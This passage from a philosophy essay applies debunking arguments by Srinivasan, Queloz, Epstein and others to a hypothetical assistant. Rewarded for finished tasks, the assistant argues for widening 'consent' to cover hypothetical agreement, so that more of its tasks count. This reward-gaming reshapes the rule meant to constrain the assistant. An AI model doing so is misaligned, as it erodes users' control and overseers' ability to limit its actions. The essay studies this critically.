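For the explanation test, Mason (2010), in *Debunking Arguments and the Genealogy of Religion and Morality*, describes a *truth-mooting* genealogy, in which the truth of a judgement plays no part in producing it and the genealogy doesn't make the judgement probable either. The second condition matters because a belief can be well founded even if its truth did nothing to cause it. Tomorrow's sunrise doesn't cause anyone to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, but the many past sunrises that do cause this belief also make it very probable.

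Whether the consent genealogy is truth-mooting depends on what training rewarded. If training had rewarded only tasks that users were later glad of, the assistant's support for the wider reading would be some evidence for that reading. Support that comes from a reward for finished tasks is much weaker evidence, though perhaps not worthless, because users generally want their tasks finished. But the same reward would also favour a reading that let in the last 10 tasks, which users would refuse. The genealogy is therefore close to truth-mooting, though a defender of the revision could fairly ask how close.

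A debunker can explain where a moral belief came from without denying that there are moral facts. Prescott-Couch, writing about Nietzsche, distinguishes off-track arguments from "explanatory" ones. In an explanatory argument, the debunker points out that we can explain people's moral beliefs without any moral facts, and treats this as evidence that there are none. Someone who is suspicious of the assistant needs only an off-track argument, so they can still believe that some uses of "consent" are better than others.

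### When a belief could not have been false

To apply the sensitivity test, we suppose that a belief is false, but some beliefs could not have been false. Moral philosophers generally hold that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If it was wrong to break a certain promise, it would be wrong to break one in exactly the same circumstances in any possible world. Clarke-Doane and Baras infer that basic moral truths, which link non-moral features to moral ones, are necessary. On the standard account of counterfactuals, any claim about what would have been the case if something impossible had been true is itself true. It is therefore trivially true that you would not have believed a basic moral truth if it had been false, so your belief counts as sensitive even if you got it from a pill.

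One could read the supposition non-trivially, but Clarke-Doane and Baras think the test would then count against too many beliefs. For example, our beliefs about which physical states go with which experiences would presumably have been the same even if the basic truths on that subject had been different.

The revision claim relies on both a principle of value and ordinary facts. The principle is perhaps that a community should count hypothetical agreement when asking people protects them very little. If that principle is true, it is probably necessarily true, and the sensitivity test can't be used to assess it. The facts include whether people read the requests they approve and whether the assistant can tell what they would have agreed to, and these could have been different. If the revision had been a bad idea, the most likely reason would be that people did read their requests or that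 the assistant guessed badly.

Clarke-Doane and Baras use this point to defend everyday moral beliefs. If Hitler had not been wicked, he would have been different in other ways too, and people's moral beliefs generally respond to such differences. The point helps the user less, because the assistant's incentives would not change if people started reading their requests. If she simply took the assistant's word that nobody reads them, she would have believed the revision claim even if people did, but she might not have if she checked the assistant's word against her own habits.

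### Safety and the stuck computer

Sensitivity is not a useful test for beliefs in necessary truths, so philosophers have turned to safety. But a belief in a necessary truth also seems trivially safe, because it could not have been false. *The Archimedean Urge* (Srinivasan 2015) gives the example of someone bad at arithmetic who correctly guesses that 236 and 582 make 818, which could not have been false. Srinivasan therefore counts a belief in a necessary truth as safe only if the person could not easily have believed the opposite by a sufficiently similar method. Someone who guesses could easily have done so.

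This version of the test is not quite enough for the assistant, because its incentive is consistent. It always argues for the wider reading, so a user who listens to it could not easily have believed the opposite. By this test, a consistent assistant produces safer beliefs than an erratic one. The user's belief would fail the test only if the assistant's incentive could easily have been different. For instance, if the company had nearly decided to reward a low rate of complaints, the assistant might have argued for the narrow reading.

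Clarke-Doane and Baras deal with consistent sources by also counting mistakes about similar questions, following Timothy Williamson. In their example, Jan asks a computer which numbers are prime, then learns that it was stuck for the last ten numbers, all of which happened to be prime. Those numbers could not have been anything but prime, and the stuck computer could not easily have given a different answer about them. But Jan's beliefs are still unsafe, because he could easily have entered a number that was not prime, and the computer would have called that prime too.

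The assistant has much the same problem. It may be right about "consent", but if its goal also contained "urgent" and "low-risk", it would favour the readings of those words that let more tasks count toward the goal. Suppose it argues for changing ten such words and only four of the changes are improvements. A user who accepts all ten arguments ends up with six false beliefs, and she formed her true belief about "consent" by the same method.

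The test's weak point is the word "similar", and Clarke-Doane and Baras say they have no helpful account of which questions are similar enough. The user's belief may pass if only questions about consent count, but it probably fails if questions about every word in the assistant's goal count.

Evidence that a belief is unsafe also doesn't always remove its justification. In another of their examples, a mad scientist rolls a die and will put your brain in a vat unless it lands on six, which it does. You could very easily have been wrong that you have hands, but learning about the die is no reason to stop believing it. Similarly, suppose the company had chosen at random between an assistant that gained from the wider reading and one that didn't, and the user had got the one that didn't. That she could easily have got the other one would have little bearing on what she should believe.

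### Is a missing connection enough?

Clarke-Doane and Baras defend Modal Security, the principle that information can undermine a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. Clarke-Doane also applies it to arguments that mathematical knowledge is impossible. If the principle is correct, many evolutionary debunking arguments fail. Learning that natural selection explains our moral beliefs, without any mention of moral truths, gives us no reason to think that those truths could easily have been different or that we could easily have believed something else. Some debunkers even insist that evolution was bound to give us certain moral beliefs. Under the principle, learning that a belief came from a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a claim or its opposite can still undermine it, because someone who took the pill could easily have ended up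 with the opposite belief.

Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, reply that the principle either rules out clear cases of undermining or fails to stop the debunker. They ask why anyone would think that a moral belief, such as the belief that promises create obligations, is safe in the first place. The answer has to go roughly like this:

1. Promises create obligations in all nearby possible worlds.
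2. Evolution would have led us to believe this in all those worlds.
3. So we could not easily have been wrong about it.

The first step is the belief that the debunker is attacking. If learning its origin undermines that belief, it also undermines the conclusion that the belief is safe. Korman and Locke say that "defeat trickles up". A debunker can therefore accept that whenever a belief is undermined, so is confidence in its safety, and still hold that the belief was undermined by its origin.

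The user could easily make the mistake that Korman and Locke describe. She might say that hypothetical agreement ought to count as consent, that the assistant would always have told her so, and that she was therefore never in danger of getting it wrong. But she believes the first claim only because of the assistant.

Korman and Locke think that, even in the case of the pill, the belief is undermined because you learn that no appropriate explanatory connection links it to the truth. Clarke-Doane and Baras suspect that this seems right only because a missing connection is a sign of unreliability in familiar cases. If you learn that you hallucinated a glass of water, you should doubt that the glass is there, because hallucination is a very unreliable guide to what is there. They also argue that a connection is not enough for reliability. Every explanation implies every logical truth. So if you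 believe a logical truth because an authority settled the matter by flipping a coin, the explanation of your belief implies that truth, even though the method was unreliable.

Much of this dispute doesn't affect the consent case. Explanation and reliability diverge mainly for truths that don't cause anything, which may include moral and mathematical truths. Whether people read the requests they approve has many effects, and if it played no part in forming the user's belief, both sides can agree that the origin of her belief counts against it. They would disagree only about the principle of value.

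### White's doubt

Naming the cause of a belief does not always count against it, though people often say "you just believe that because..." as a criticism. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with someone who believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Other causes, such as a religious upbringing, are not themselves reasons for what people believe. White doubts that pointing to such causes raises any distinct challenge.

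The doubt can be put as a dilemma. If the origin of a belief is evidence that the person's method is unreliable, then the unreliability is what counts against the belief, and a bad track record would have shown it just as well. Otherwise, it's hard to see why the origin should matter, since everyone's beliefs depend on accidents of birth and education. Srinivasan, who shares White's pessimism, points out that she believes Paris is the capital of France because someone taught her so.

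It is hard to find a principle that counts against beliefs with suspicious origins but not against other beliefs. One candidate is that knowledge requires sensitivity, meaning that you would not hold the belief if it were false. If you were a brain in a vat with no hands, you would still believe that you weren't, so your belief that you aren't is insensitive. On this principle, you don't know that you aren't such a brain, and it seems to follow that you don't know you have hands.

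A debunker might instead argue that if a belief's origin has nothing to do with the truth, the belief is perhaps no more than 50% likely to be true. Srinivasan replies that this is its probability given *only* the origin, while the relevant probability is the one given everything you know. Suppose Mary, who tells the truth half the time, says that Liz is in Hawaii, but you have just seen Liz in Oxford. You know more than what Mary said, and that changes the probability. The debunker will want to exclude anything you seem to know through the suspect belief, but sceptics about the external world exclude perceptual knowledge in much the same way, and most debunkers don't want to accept that scepticism.

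### Methods, self-defeat and luck

Srinivasan considers safety the debunker's best hope, but thinks it leads to a deadlock over what a person's method was. A critic might tell her that she is a feminist only because of a leftist education, and that a different education would have given her other views. He takes her method to be believing whatever her political upbringing taught her, which is clearly unsafe. She replies that her method is to reflect on women's experiences, including her own, using feminist theory. The critic will object that she has to assume feminism is true to call this a better method. But he treats it as indoctrination only by assuming that she doesn't know what she claims to know. Srinivasan finds no neutral way to settle what her method was. If we describe methods very broadly, almost no belief is reliable, and if we describe them narrowly enough, every belief is.

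Srinivasan's next objection is that sweeping debunking arguments defeat themselves. Anyone who wants to debunk all of philosophy, or all beliefs that depend on one's culture, needs a principle about knowledge, such as that knowledge requires safety. But people's views about such principles also depend on their education. Srinivasan remarks that philosophers trained at Oxford in recent years are much more likely to accept the safety principle. If contingent origins undermine beliefs, they undermine belief in the principle too.

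Some debunkers answer that they rely on good scientific practice rather than philosophical intuition. In *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan replies that scientific practice may support a general concern with reliability, but that nobody has tested anything as specific as the debunker's premises. She doesn't conclude that we can ignore the debunker, because an argument that defeats itself may still have a true conclusion, and people who already accept its premises face a problem by their own standards.

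Finally, a believer can accept that her views depend on an accident of history and say the accident was fortunate. Srinivasan calls this *genealogical luck*. Because we were born after Darwin published his theory, we know that living things only appear to be designed. William Paley, who defended the argument from design, was unlucky because he died four years before Darwin was born. There is nothing odd about calling him unlucky, since he would presumably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence.

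Moral and religious disagreements can be harder. Srinivasan doubts that argument alone would persuade a sincere Catholic theologian that homosexuality is permissible. The two of them may be equally careful and know the same facts, and her only reason for thinking that she is the lucky one is that she is right about homosexuality. She does not think this circularity prevents her from knowing it. But the same reasoning can't help someone who has already lost confidence in the belief, because that person can't use the belief as a premise. Srinivasan also thinks it matters who claims to be lucky. People have often used such claims to justify domination, and she is more troubled by those who want to spread "Western" values by force than by black women who say that their position lets them see things about society that others miss.

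### One recent change with a known beneficiary

White and Srinivasan mostly have in mind large bodies of belief, such as morality or a culture's philosophy, whose causes may go back centuries. The revision claim about consent is a single belief that spread recently, and we can identify what gained from it. Neither discusses a case like this, so the assessment that follows extends their arguments.

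The objection that the debunking argument defeats itself is the easiest to answer. The debunker relies on the principle that sources arguing for whatever benefits them are poor guides on those matters. People accepted this principle long before there were AI assistants, so the assistant's incentive can't explain why they accept it. The objection would be a problem if the user had learned the principle from the same assistant. The debunker must also assume that learning about a bad source can remove a person's justification, which a few philosophers deny. Those philosophers would have to say much the same about someone who learns that a red light is shining on a surface that looks red to them.

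White's doubt may well be correct here without much harming the debunker's case. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" for the ordinary practice of rejecting what people tell us because they are biased. Tracing the revision claim to the assistant's payoff may be only an instance of this. It would still count against the user's belief, as it would if she discovered that a friend who recommended a pension plan earned a commission on it. How strongly it counts would depend on the evidence of bias.

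The deadlock over methods is more serious. The user can say that she didn't simply trust the assistant, but considered its argument about people who click without reading and found it convincing. The debunker will reply that her method was to accept arguments from a source that profits from their conclusion. Unlike Srinivasan and her critic, these two could run an experiment. Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 people with no view about hypothetical agreement to two versions of the assistant, 100 to each. The version that gains from the wider reading persuades 70 users to adopt it. The version that gains from the narrow reading persuades 65 to keep it. If one reading is better, at least 65 of the 135 persuaded users are now wrong, and the researchers can work this out without knowing which reading is better.

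This doesn't completely settle what the user's method was. She can still say that she responded to a good argument and the other group fell for a bad one. But they presumably think the same about her, so she needs some sign besides her agreement with the conclusion that her argument was better.

She might also claim that she was lucky and the assistant's incentives happened to lead her to a better concept. On factual questions, her case is more like Paley's than the theologian's, because she can check. Researchers can measure how often people read requests, and can ask users afterwards whether they minded the extra 30 tasks. The value of being asked is harder to check. Two users could agree on all of those findings and still disagree about whether a person who would have said yes has any complaint if nobody asked. If each holds the view that benefited her own assistant, neither can claim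 to be the lucky one without circular reasoning.

Srinivasan does give an example in which such a circle seems acceptable. You discover that your friend Robert, whose judgement you have always trusted, thinks that homosexuality is immoral. It seems reasonable to conclude that his judgement is impaired on this subject, even though your only reason for thinking so is that homosexuality is not immoral. But your conviction didn't come from Robert, whereas the user's belief about consent came from the assistant, so she is in a worse position to use it in the assistant's defence. A nurse would be better placed if, before she spoke to the assistant, she had long thought it right to treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree. Her earlier view is similar, but it is about people who can't be asked, and the assistant's users can be.

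## Can a concept be debunked if it is neither true nor false?

Sensitivity and safety are tests of beliefs, such as a user's belief in the revision claim. But suppose a young man grows up using the assistant and learns the word "consent" in its wider sense. He has never heard anyone argue that people ought to count hypothetical agreement as consent, so he has no belief in the revision claim for a debunker to attack. He uses the concept, which on its own is neither true nor false.

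Queloz argues that a genealogy can discredit a concept even if the concept is neither true nor false. To debunk something, in the wider sense of the word, is to deflate it or show it in its true light, though philosophers now often use "debunk" to mean "show to be false". Queloz thinks a genealogy can debunk in this wider sense in three ways, which he calls epistemological, metaphysical and ethical debunking. The labels refer to the grounds of the criticism, not its subject, so most of the familiar arguments against moral beliefs count as epistemological.

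### Claims that come with a concept

Epistemological debunking attacks a claim that anyone who uses the concept is committed to. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. Philosophers call this problem with the concept reference failure. It discredits what Joyce calls "positive beliefs", meaning those that require phlogiston to exist, such as a chemist's belief that a candle gives off phlogiston. The chemist can still believe that he used to believe in phlogiston. A genealogy can raise doubts of this sort by explaining people's use of a concept without mentioning anything that the concept refers to. Queloz thinks Joyce's Napoleon pill works this way.

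A concept that refers to something may still presuppose a false claim. Matti Eklund's example is "slutty", which applies to some behaviour but presupposes false claims about how to judge that behaviour. Asking when such a concept formed and in whose interest can draw attention to claims that its users take for granted.

The wider concept of consent requires facts about what a user would have said. For many of the 30 extra tasks, such facts clearly exist. For example, the user would have let the assistant move a meeting that clashed with her flight. But suppose that for 8 of the 30, her answer would have depended on how the assistant phrased the request. Then there may be no fact about whether she would have agreed, and it would be a mistake to say that the assistant had her consent. This defect affects only some uses of the concept, and it would exist no matter who had gained from the change.

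The wider concept's presupposition is more serious. When people say that someone consented, they usually imply that someone else may go ahead. If they keep using the word this way, the wider concept presupposes that hypothetical agreement gives permission just as actual agreement does. This is close to the revision claim, so the debunker can apply the same tests as before. The young man is committed to this presupposition even though he has never thought about it. He could avoid the commitment by treating "consent" as a label for whatever users would accept, with no implication about what the assistant may do. But then an instruction to act only with consent would no longer do what its designers wanted.

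Queloz denies that an unsupported claim is either necessary or sufficient for debunking a concept. Scientists knowingly use idealisations that refer to nothing real, and this does not make those concepts any worse. Other concepts involve no obvious mistake but are still objectionable. For example, some critics reject the concept of race because modern genetics shows that it refers to nothing. Their objection does not count against a more superficial conception of race that has nothing to do with ancestry or genes. Such a conception does apply to people, and Queloz thinks that criticism of it has to consider why people use it. He warns that calling an ethical failing an error can be a way of evading it.

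### Concepts that do not match the world

To debunk a concept metaphysically is to argue that it does not fit the world's structure. The standard example is Nelson Goodman's invented concept *grue*. Something examined before a certain time is grue if it is green, and something examined later is grue if it is blue. People could form true and justified beliefs about which things are grue, but the concept does not match how coloured things behave. The philosopher Theodore Sider says that a community whose beliefs were all true and justified could still have "the wrong concepts". A genealogy supports this kind of criticism if it shows that people came to use a concept for reasons unrelated to the world's structure.

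The wider concept of consent looks a little like grue, because it combines cases where people said yes with cases where they merely would have. The debunker can add that the assistant joined the two because both let tasks count. However, Queloz doubts that all concepts are meant to match the structure of the world. Many ethical, political and legal concepts mainly guide and coordinate behaviour. The narrow concept of consent isn't a natural category either, since it covers nods, signatures and ticks in boxes. Sider himself thinks that only some concepts, such as those of fundamental physics, have any chance of matching the world's basic structure, and that the choice between others equally far from it is "insubstantial".

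A different example from Queloz fits the consent case better. He imagines children who grow up partly in virtual reality and pick up concepts there that fit the physical world badly. The young man may have learned "consent" from an assistant that books tables and files receipts, where its guesses are usually right and its mistakes do little harm. If he then takes a job in a hospital, his concept will be better suited to filing receipts than to surgery. The problem is more naturally described as patients needing something from the concept that people filing receipts do not. Whether the concept fails to match the world is debatable.

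### What people need a concept for

Needs are the basis of ethical debunking. Unlike the need for air, the need for a concept arises from a person's particular concerns, limited capacities and circumstances. Queloz uses the term *need matrix* for a combination of these that makes a concept useful. We need the concept of causation, for example, because we want to change things to our advantage, can intervene in the world, and live in a world where causal reasoning works. Intelligent trees that could only watch would have no use for it. Frank Ramsey suggested that people need the concept of probability because they have to act on beliefs they are unsure of. A hiker who is fairly confident of being on the right path can use it to say how confident they are and to compare judgments with others.

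A genealogist finds a need matrix by going back to a simple situation, real or imagined, in which people lacked the concept, and working out what might have driven them to introduce it. This also makes the concept easier to evaluate, because any widely used concept has countless effects and the need matrix helps to pick out the ones that matter. Queloz then considers three ways the result can count against a concept.

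One reason a concept may be pointless for us is that we no longer have the need it served. Some social scientists think the concept of honour arose among people who owned cattle, could do little to stop thieves and had no strong central institutions to enforce property rights. Someone who treats a small theft as an offence against their honour, and retaliates even when this harms them more than losing the animal did, discourages other thieves. People with police and courts have less need for such a deterrent. To that extent the concept is pointless for them, though it may be useful in other ways.

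A concept can also meet a need badly. Quentin Skinner's history of liberty suggests that people need a concept of liberty, but the now dominant conception, freedom from interference, serves them less well than the older idea of freedom from domination. On the older conception, a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree. The genealogy debunks one conception of liberty and gives people a reason to revive another.

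A concept may also serve a concern that we oppose. In Queloz's example, a young woman who has organised her life around chastity stops believing that the concept comes from divine commands and begins to suspect that it now mainly serves men who want to restrain women's sexual behaviour. The concept meets their need to her detriment, so she has a reason to stop thinking in those terms.

Each reading of "consent" has its own need matrix. People need the narrow reading if they want to control what others do on their behalf, and those others can act but can't reliably tell what the people they act for want. Requiring an explicit yes protects people from bad guesses. People need something like the wider reading if they want things done but get a great many requests and have little attention to spare, as a user with 200 requests a day does. A user who gets 4 a day has little use for the wider concept,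 just as someone protected by a police force has little use for the concept of honour.

Even the busy user may do better by approving whole classes of task in advance, such as any refund under £20. If these standing permissions covered 25 of the 30 extra tasks, she would get most of the relief without leaving the assistant to guess what she wants. The wider concept would then resemble liberty as non-interference, since it would meet a real need less well than an alternative.

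The comparison with chastity is harder to make. Queloz derives conceptual needs from what people care about, and an assistant that argues for the wider reading out of trained habit may not care about anything. An incentive can still explain why the assistant promotes the concept, but the incentive isn't obviously a concern that someone could oppose. The company does have concerns, such as selling subscriptions, and users might object to a concept that mainly serves those. But a debunker who relies on the company's concerns needs evidence that the concept serves them.

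### Rejecting a concept without rejecting the claims

Joyce holds that whatever undermines a concept also undermines the beliefs that use it. Queloz thinks this is true only in special cases, where the belief requires that the thing the concept refers to exists, and the genealogy discredits the concept by giving reasons to doubt that the thing exists. Ethical debunking does not give such reasons.

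The young woman who gives up the concept of chastity can agree that claims about who is chaste are as true and well justified as ever, and even that people who make them have knowledge. Queloz thinks the concept is coercive partly because it is fairly easy to tell whether it applies to someone, which leaves people little room to dispute the verdict. But the woman doesn't want this knowledge, and she stops using the concept to decide how to live.

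In the same way, a user might accept the assistant's report that it had her consent for 90 tasks. By the new usage the report is true, and it is justified if the assistant has good evidence of what she would have accepted. She can still reject that usage without finding anything false in the report, because the figure of 90 doesn't show something she cares about, that she said yes to only 60 of the tasks.

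Queloz also accepts that the same genealogy can debunk a concept for one person and vindicate it for another. A manager who gets 200 requests a day and a pensioner who gets 4 could agree about everything the assistant has done and still reasonably use different concepts of consent. Queloz counts this as an advantage because it lets us treat some disputes over concepts as political conflicts without assuming that one side has made a mistake. It also means the debunker can no longer say that the origin of the wider concept counts against it for everybody.

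### What a concept does

Srinivasan doubts that genealogies can show that beliefs are unjustified, but she thinks they have another use. She reads Foucault as less interested in whether our ways of representing the world were justified than in what they did, such as which practices they sustained and which possibilities they closed off. Similarly, she takes Nietzsche's main charge against modern morality to be that its function is to hold back exceptional people, and that this effect helps explain why it arose and why it lasts.

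Her main recent example is the historian Samuel Moyn, who traces the rise of human rights discourse to the collapse of the post-war order in the 1970s. He suggests that this discourse helped legitimize Western intervention in a postcolonial era and allowed global inequality to grow by focusing on whether people have enough and neglecting whether they have equal shares. In *Shaming Human Rights*, a review of Moyn's book *Not Enough*, De Búrca (2018) describes material equality as the book's primary if not sole concern.

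Tasioulas (2014), one of the philosophers Moyn criticised, replies in *Philosophizing the Real World of Human Rights* that Moyn mistreats his arguments, although he believes they both want scholars to engage critically with human rights in practice. In a passage that Srinivasan quotes, Tasioulas objects to holding human rights responsible for what does or doesn't happen in the world. He argues that one might as well say justice, mercy and love have not "done enough" to transform it. He thinks this confuses human rights, which are genuine moral demands, with the fallible measures people take to meet them. Zysset (2019), in *Human Rights*, a review of the book in which the exchange appeared, explains that Tasioulas derives these demands from universal human interests that are weighty enough to create duties. If so, the effects of talking about human rights don't directly bear on which rights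 there are.

Srinivasan replies that Moyn's claim is presumably about the discourse of human rights, and doesn't blame human rights themselves. On this account, the discourse lets powerful agents maintain forms of domination while appearing to serve justice, and it succeeded partly because it legitimated the status quo. The link between human rights and inequality is therefore not a coincidence, even though it isn't conceptually necessary.

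Flynn (2018), in *Genealogies of Human Rights*, argues that Moyn and Tasioulas are talking past each other about the function of human rights. This seems right, because both their main claims could be true. Etinson (2018), in *Human Rights*, introducing the book that contains the exchange, points out that slavery was just as much a human rights violation when most of the planet thought it permissible. But Etinson also says that belief in human rights might do more harm than good, and that this might be a reason to rethink how, or even whether, to institutionalise and spread morally justified rights.

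The same could be true of consent. Perhaps hypothetical agreement gives permission in some circumstances, and a philosopher might establish this moral claim without studying any AI. Adopting a word that treats hypothetical agreement like actual agreement could still harm the public, if assistants then stop asking people things they would have wanted to be asked. This second claim is about the effects of millions of people and machines using the word.

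Functional claims such as Moyn's need an explanation, because a concept's effects come after the concept and it is unclear how they could explain why it exists. Srinivasan says there is no puzzle if somebody introduced the concept for the sake of its effects. If nobody did, something must have selected it because of them, as natural selection favours useful organs. She leaves open what could do this in a society. For an AI, training is an obvious candidate, and it would explain why the assistant argues for the wider concept. A debunker would need a second mechanism to explain why the public keeps the concept, and the most plausible one may be that people find it convenient.

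Srinivasan also discusses an older argument by Catharine MacKinnon that the legal concept of rape is presented as neutral but reflects a male point of view. For example, the law takes account of the accused man's state of mind. This, she said, fits men's experience that women they know meaningfully consent to sex with them, whereas women most often experience rape by men they know. Far less is at stake with the assistant's wider concept, but its structure is somewhat similar in that the party that needs consent also judges whether it has it.

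A critic who exposes a concept's function may have nothing to replace the concept with. Zysset notes that Moyn's chapter criticises the existing theories of human rights without developing an alternative. But Srinivasan thinks a genealogy can also guide *worldmaking*, her term for changing the world by changing how people represent it. Sometimes the new representation has ordinary causal effects. When people speak of sex workers instead of prostitutes, for instance, it becomes natural to ask about their labour rights. In other cases the new representation makes new things true. Widening "consent", for example, would make it true that the assistant had consent for 30 more tasks.

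If a genealogy shows that somebody's advocacy brought about this change, it also suggests that other people's advocacy could reverse it. But Srinivasan stresses that changing one's own way of speaking is hardly enough. A new description has to win acceptance over the dominant one, even among people whose interests it threatens. If a user privately goes back to the narrow concept of consent, the assistant can still carry on with all 90 tasks, because its goal depends on how the community uses the word.

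### Is the history dispensable?

One objection is that none of this criticism requires a genealogy, because one could find out whether a concept serves people badly by looking at what it does now. Epstein (2010), in *History and the Critique of Social Concepts*, states this objection as a dilemma. Suppose a practice began for deplorable reasons. If it is no longer oppressive, its origin is irrelevant. If it is still oppressive, one can discover this by studying present-day society, so its origin is redundant.

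Epstein accepts that history has some modest uses. Some claims are partly about the past. For example, if a government is legitimate only if people chose it democratically, then calling it legitimate is partly a claim about how it came to power. History can also be evidence about the present. If politicians drew a district's boundaries to limit the power of black voters, there is reason to doubt people who now say that the boundaries protect minorities. And learning about the past can make current arrangements look less inevitable, though spending a year in another country can do this too. In these cases history is the same kind of evidence as any other, and a bad origin matters only as a hint about present motives.

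To find a case where it does matter, Epstein looks at how words get their meanings. He assumes that facts outside speakers' minds help determine what a word means, so a whole community can be mistaken about it. On a well-known view, for example, "water" refers to H₂O because that is what people were pointing at when they introduced the word, even though they knew no chemistry. Only some of the facts in a word's history contribute to its meaning. The Nazis had the concept of a paperweight, but an analysis of paperweights doesn't need to mention Nazism.

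Epstein then borrows Freud's speculation that justice is a product of childhood envy. If people introduced the word "justice" by pointing at decisions that were in fact motivated by envy, and this motive helped to fix what the word means, then the envy would be essential to the word's meaning what it does. Epstein would call such a word *rotten*. He thinks a rotten word may deserve criticism even if people use it to say true things and it oppresses nobody.

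On this account, the wider sense of "consent" is probably not rotten. People could have started counting hypothetical agreement as consent because they were tired of being asked. The word would then have meant the same thing even if the assistant had gained nothing, so the assistant's gain is not essential to its meaning.

It is also unclear why rottenness should matter if it has no bad effects. Epstein compares a rotten word to "hysteric" in an imaginary society that has ended the oppression of women. If the word still associated women with irrational emotion, he says, people should clearly replace it. But the problem with "hysteric" is part of its meaning, whereas a rotten word can mean exactly the same as an innocent one. Epstein himself says rottenness does not force us to abandon a concept, and that most rotten concepts are also oppressive.

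He also suggests using history to find out what a word means, which seems more useful here. An assistant might teach people the wider sense of "consent" by repeatedly telling them that it had their consent for particular tasks. *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation* (Queloz and Bieber, 2021) describes a similar change that Victor Klemperer recorded in Germany. For twelve years, Nazi propaganda increasingly reserved the vocabulary of heroism for military daring. No one had to define the word, and after the war Klemperer found that young people who sincerely wanted to fill the gaps in their education still thought of heroism in this way without realising it.

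If an assistant's examples fix the new meaning of "consent", that meaning depends on what the examples have in common. The assistant may have mostly chosen tasks that nobody would notice, so that the word now covers those tasks, while users may assume it covers tasks they would have agreed to. Users might have to study the history of the examples to find this out, and they would want to know it whether or not they cared about the assistant's motives.

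Apart from such cases, the objection is largely correct. Queloz says that genealogy is particularly well suited to revealing what a concept is for, but allows that there may be other ways to find out. He also accepts openly imaginary genealogies, such as David Hume's and Edward Craig's. If an imaginary story can identify the need behind a concept, the criticism can't depend on the concept's actual cause. A user can see that standing permissions would suit her better than the wider concept of consent without knowing who first promoted that concept. A critic can therefore make the case against it before anyone retrains the assistant without an incentive to promote the concept.

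The cause matters more if the critic says that the usage persists *because* the assistant gains from it, since that claim implies a prediction. Suppose users return to the narrow sense of "consent" and set up standing permissions for 25 of the 30 extra tasks. If people had adopted the wider sense for convenience, there should be little pressure to bring it back. If the assistant's payoff was driving the change, the assistant should keep pressing for the other 5 tasks, perhaps under a new name such as "implied approval". But this prediction depends on the payoff still existing. If the company had removed it a year earlier, the payoff would no longer be a reason to expect further pressure, although the word's history would be the same.

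History is also good evidence when a concept's effects are hard to observe, as they often are after a recent change. Suppose the wider sense of "consent" is two years old and has not yet reached hospitals or courts. Critics can't yet examine its effects there, but the assistant's incentive suggests what to look for. An assistant that earns points for every finished task and loses them only for complaints would gain most from tasks that users never find out about. Critics should therefore check those tasks first. Epstein could fairly say that this is just ordinary evidence, but it may be the only evidence available at the time.

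### When the AI's gain is nobody's loss

Chastity, in the example above, serves some people's concerns but leaves another person worse off. An AI, however, can gain without making anyone worse off. If the assistant completes 30 more tasks that its user is glad of, and saves her an hour of answering requests, its score rises and she benefits too. Queloz says a genealogy can vindicate a concept for people who share the concern it serves. The user wants her tasks finished, so learning that the wider concept gets more of them finished could make her more willing to use it.

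A debunker therefore has to show that somebody loses from the concept, not just that the AI gains. The obvious place to look is where the assistant's interests differ from the user's. The assistant's score counts each of the 10 tasks she would refuse as much as each of the 30 she would accept. Suppose it judges that she would have agreed to 36 tasks, and is right about 30 and wrong about 6. It gains from all 36, while she gains from 30 and has 6 that she didn't want. She may still be better off overall if those 6 are calendar entries, but not if one of them is a large payment that she can't recover.

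Even if the assistant never guesses wrong, users may lose some of their control over it. Queloz and Bieber imagine a government, or a private actor such as a corporation, that could get people to adopt any concept it liked. It could give them a concept of legitimacy whose criteria its own rule was bound to meet. People who applied the concept correctly would have to conclude that the rule was legitimate. Power would then have produced the consent that was supposed to constrain it, and Queloz and Bieber hold that consent engineered this way is not real consent.

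Queloz and Bieber are writing about political consent, but the assistant's position is similar on a small scale. The consent requirement is supposed to limit what the assistant does. If the assistant also influences what counts as consent, the requirement limits it less, even while users welcome every task it does. Queloz and Bieber borrow the political theorist Judith Shklar's idea that we should allow institutions only as much power as we are willing to see in the wrong hands. The same caution would apply to an assistant whose interests currently match its users', because its next version may have different incentives, and by then people will have lost the habit of expecting to be asked.

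The strength of this reason depends on how much influence the assistant has. Queloz and Bieber mainly discuss complete control over people's concepts. They say that their argument weakens as control becomes more limited, and that other reasons can outweigh it. They also think that some institutions should have such control. For example, the World Health Organization regularly revises its classification of diseases, which helps doctors mean the same thing by a medical term. But they want control over concepts to be open, limited to a particular domain, and held by people who are accountable to others. An assistant that argues for its reading of "consent" is open about the proposal, but may not be open about what it gains. Its users can't vote it out, and its influence is harder to keep within one domain because people use the same word in medicine and law.

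A defender of the assistant can reply that the assistant cannot impose a concept on anyone. It offered users an argument about people who click without reading, and they were free to reject it. Queloz and Bieber could hardly object to that, since they want conceptual change to depend on persuasion. But they add that no sharp line separates the force of an argument from other kinds of influence, because even the best real-life arguments persuade partly through things like the speaker's charisma.

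## If the change has good arguments behind it, does its origin still matter?

If the assistant's argument for the wider reading of "consent" is good, perhaps it doesn't matter why the assistant made it. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave a classic reason for thinking so in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), where he distinguished the context of discovery (how somebody arrived at a theory) from the context of justification (how well the evidence supports it). If a chemist gets a hypothesis from a dream and then confirms it in the laboratory, the dream is no reason to reject it. According to Srinivasan, Reichenbach seems to have drawn the distinction partly to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. He wrote the book in Istanbul, where he had fled in 1933 after losing his post in Berlin.

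Under this distinction, disliking the source of a good idea is not a reason to reject it, and the same should hold for an argument about consent. But the distinction leaves open whether someone who accepts the idea is justified in being as confident as they are.

### Oxford or Harvard

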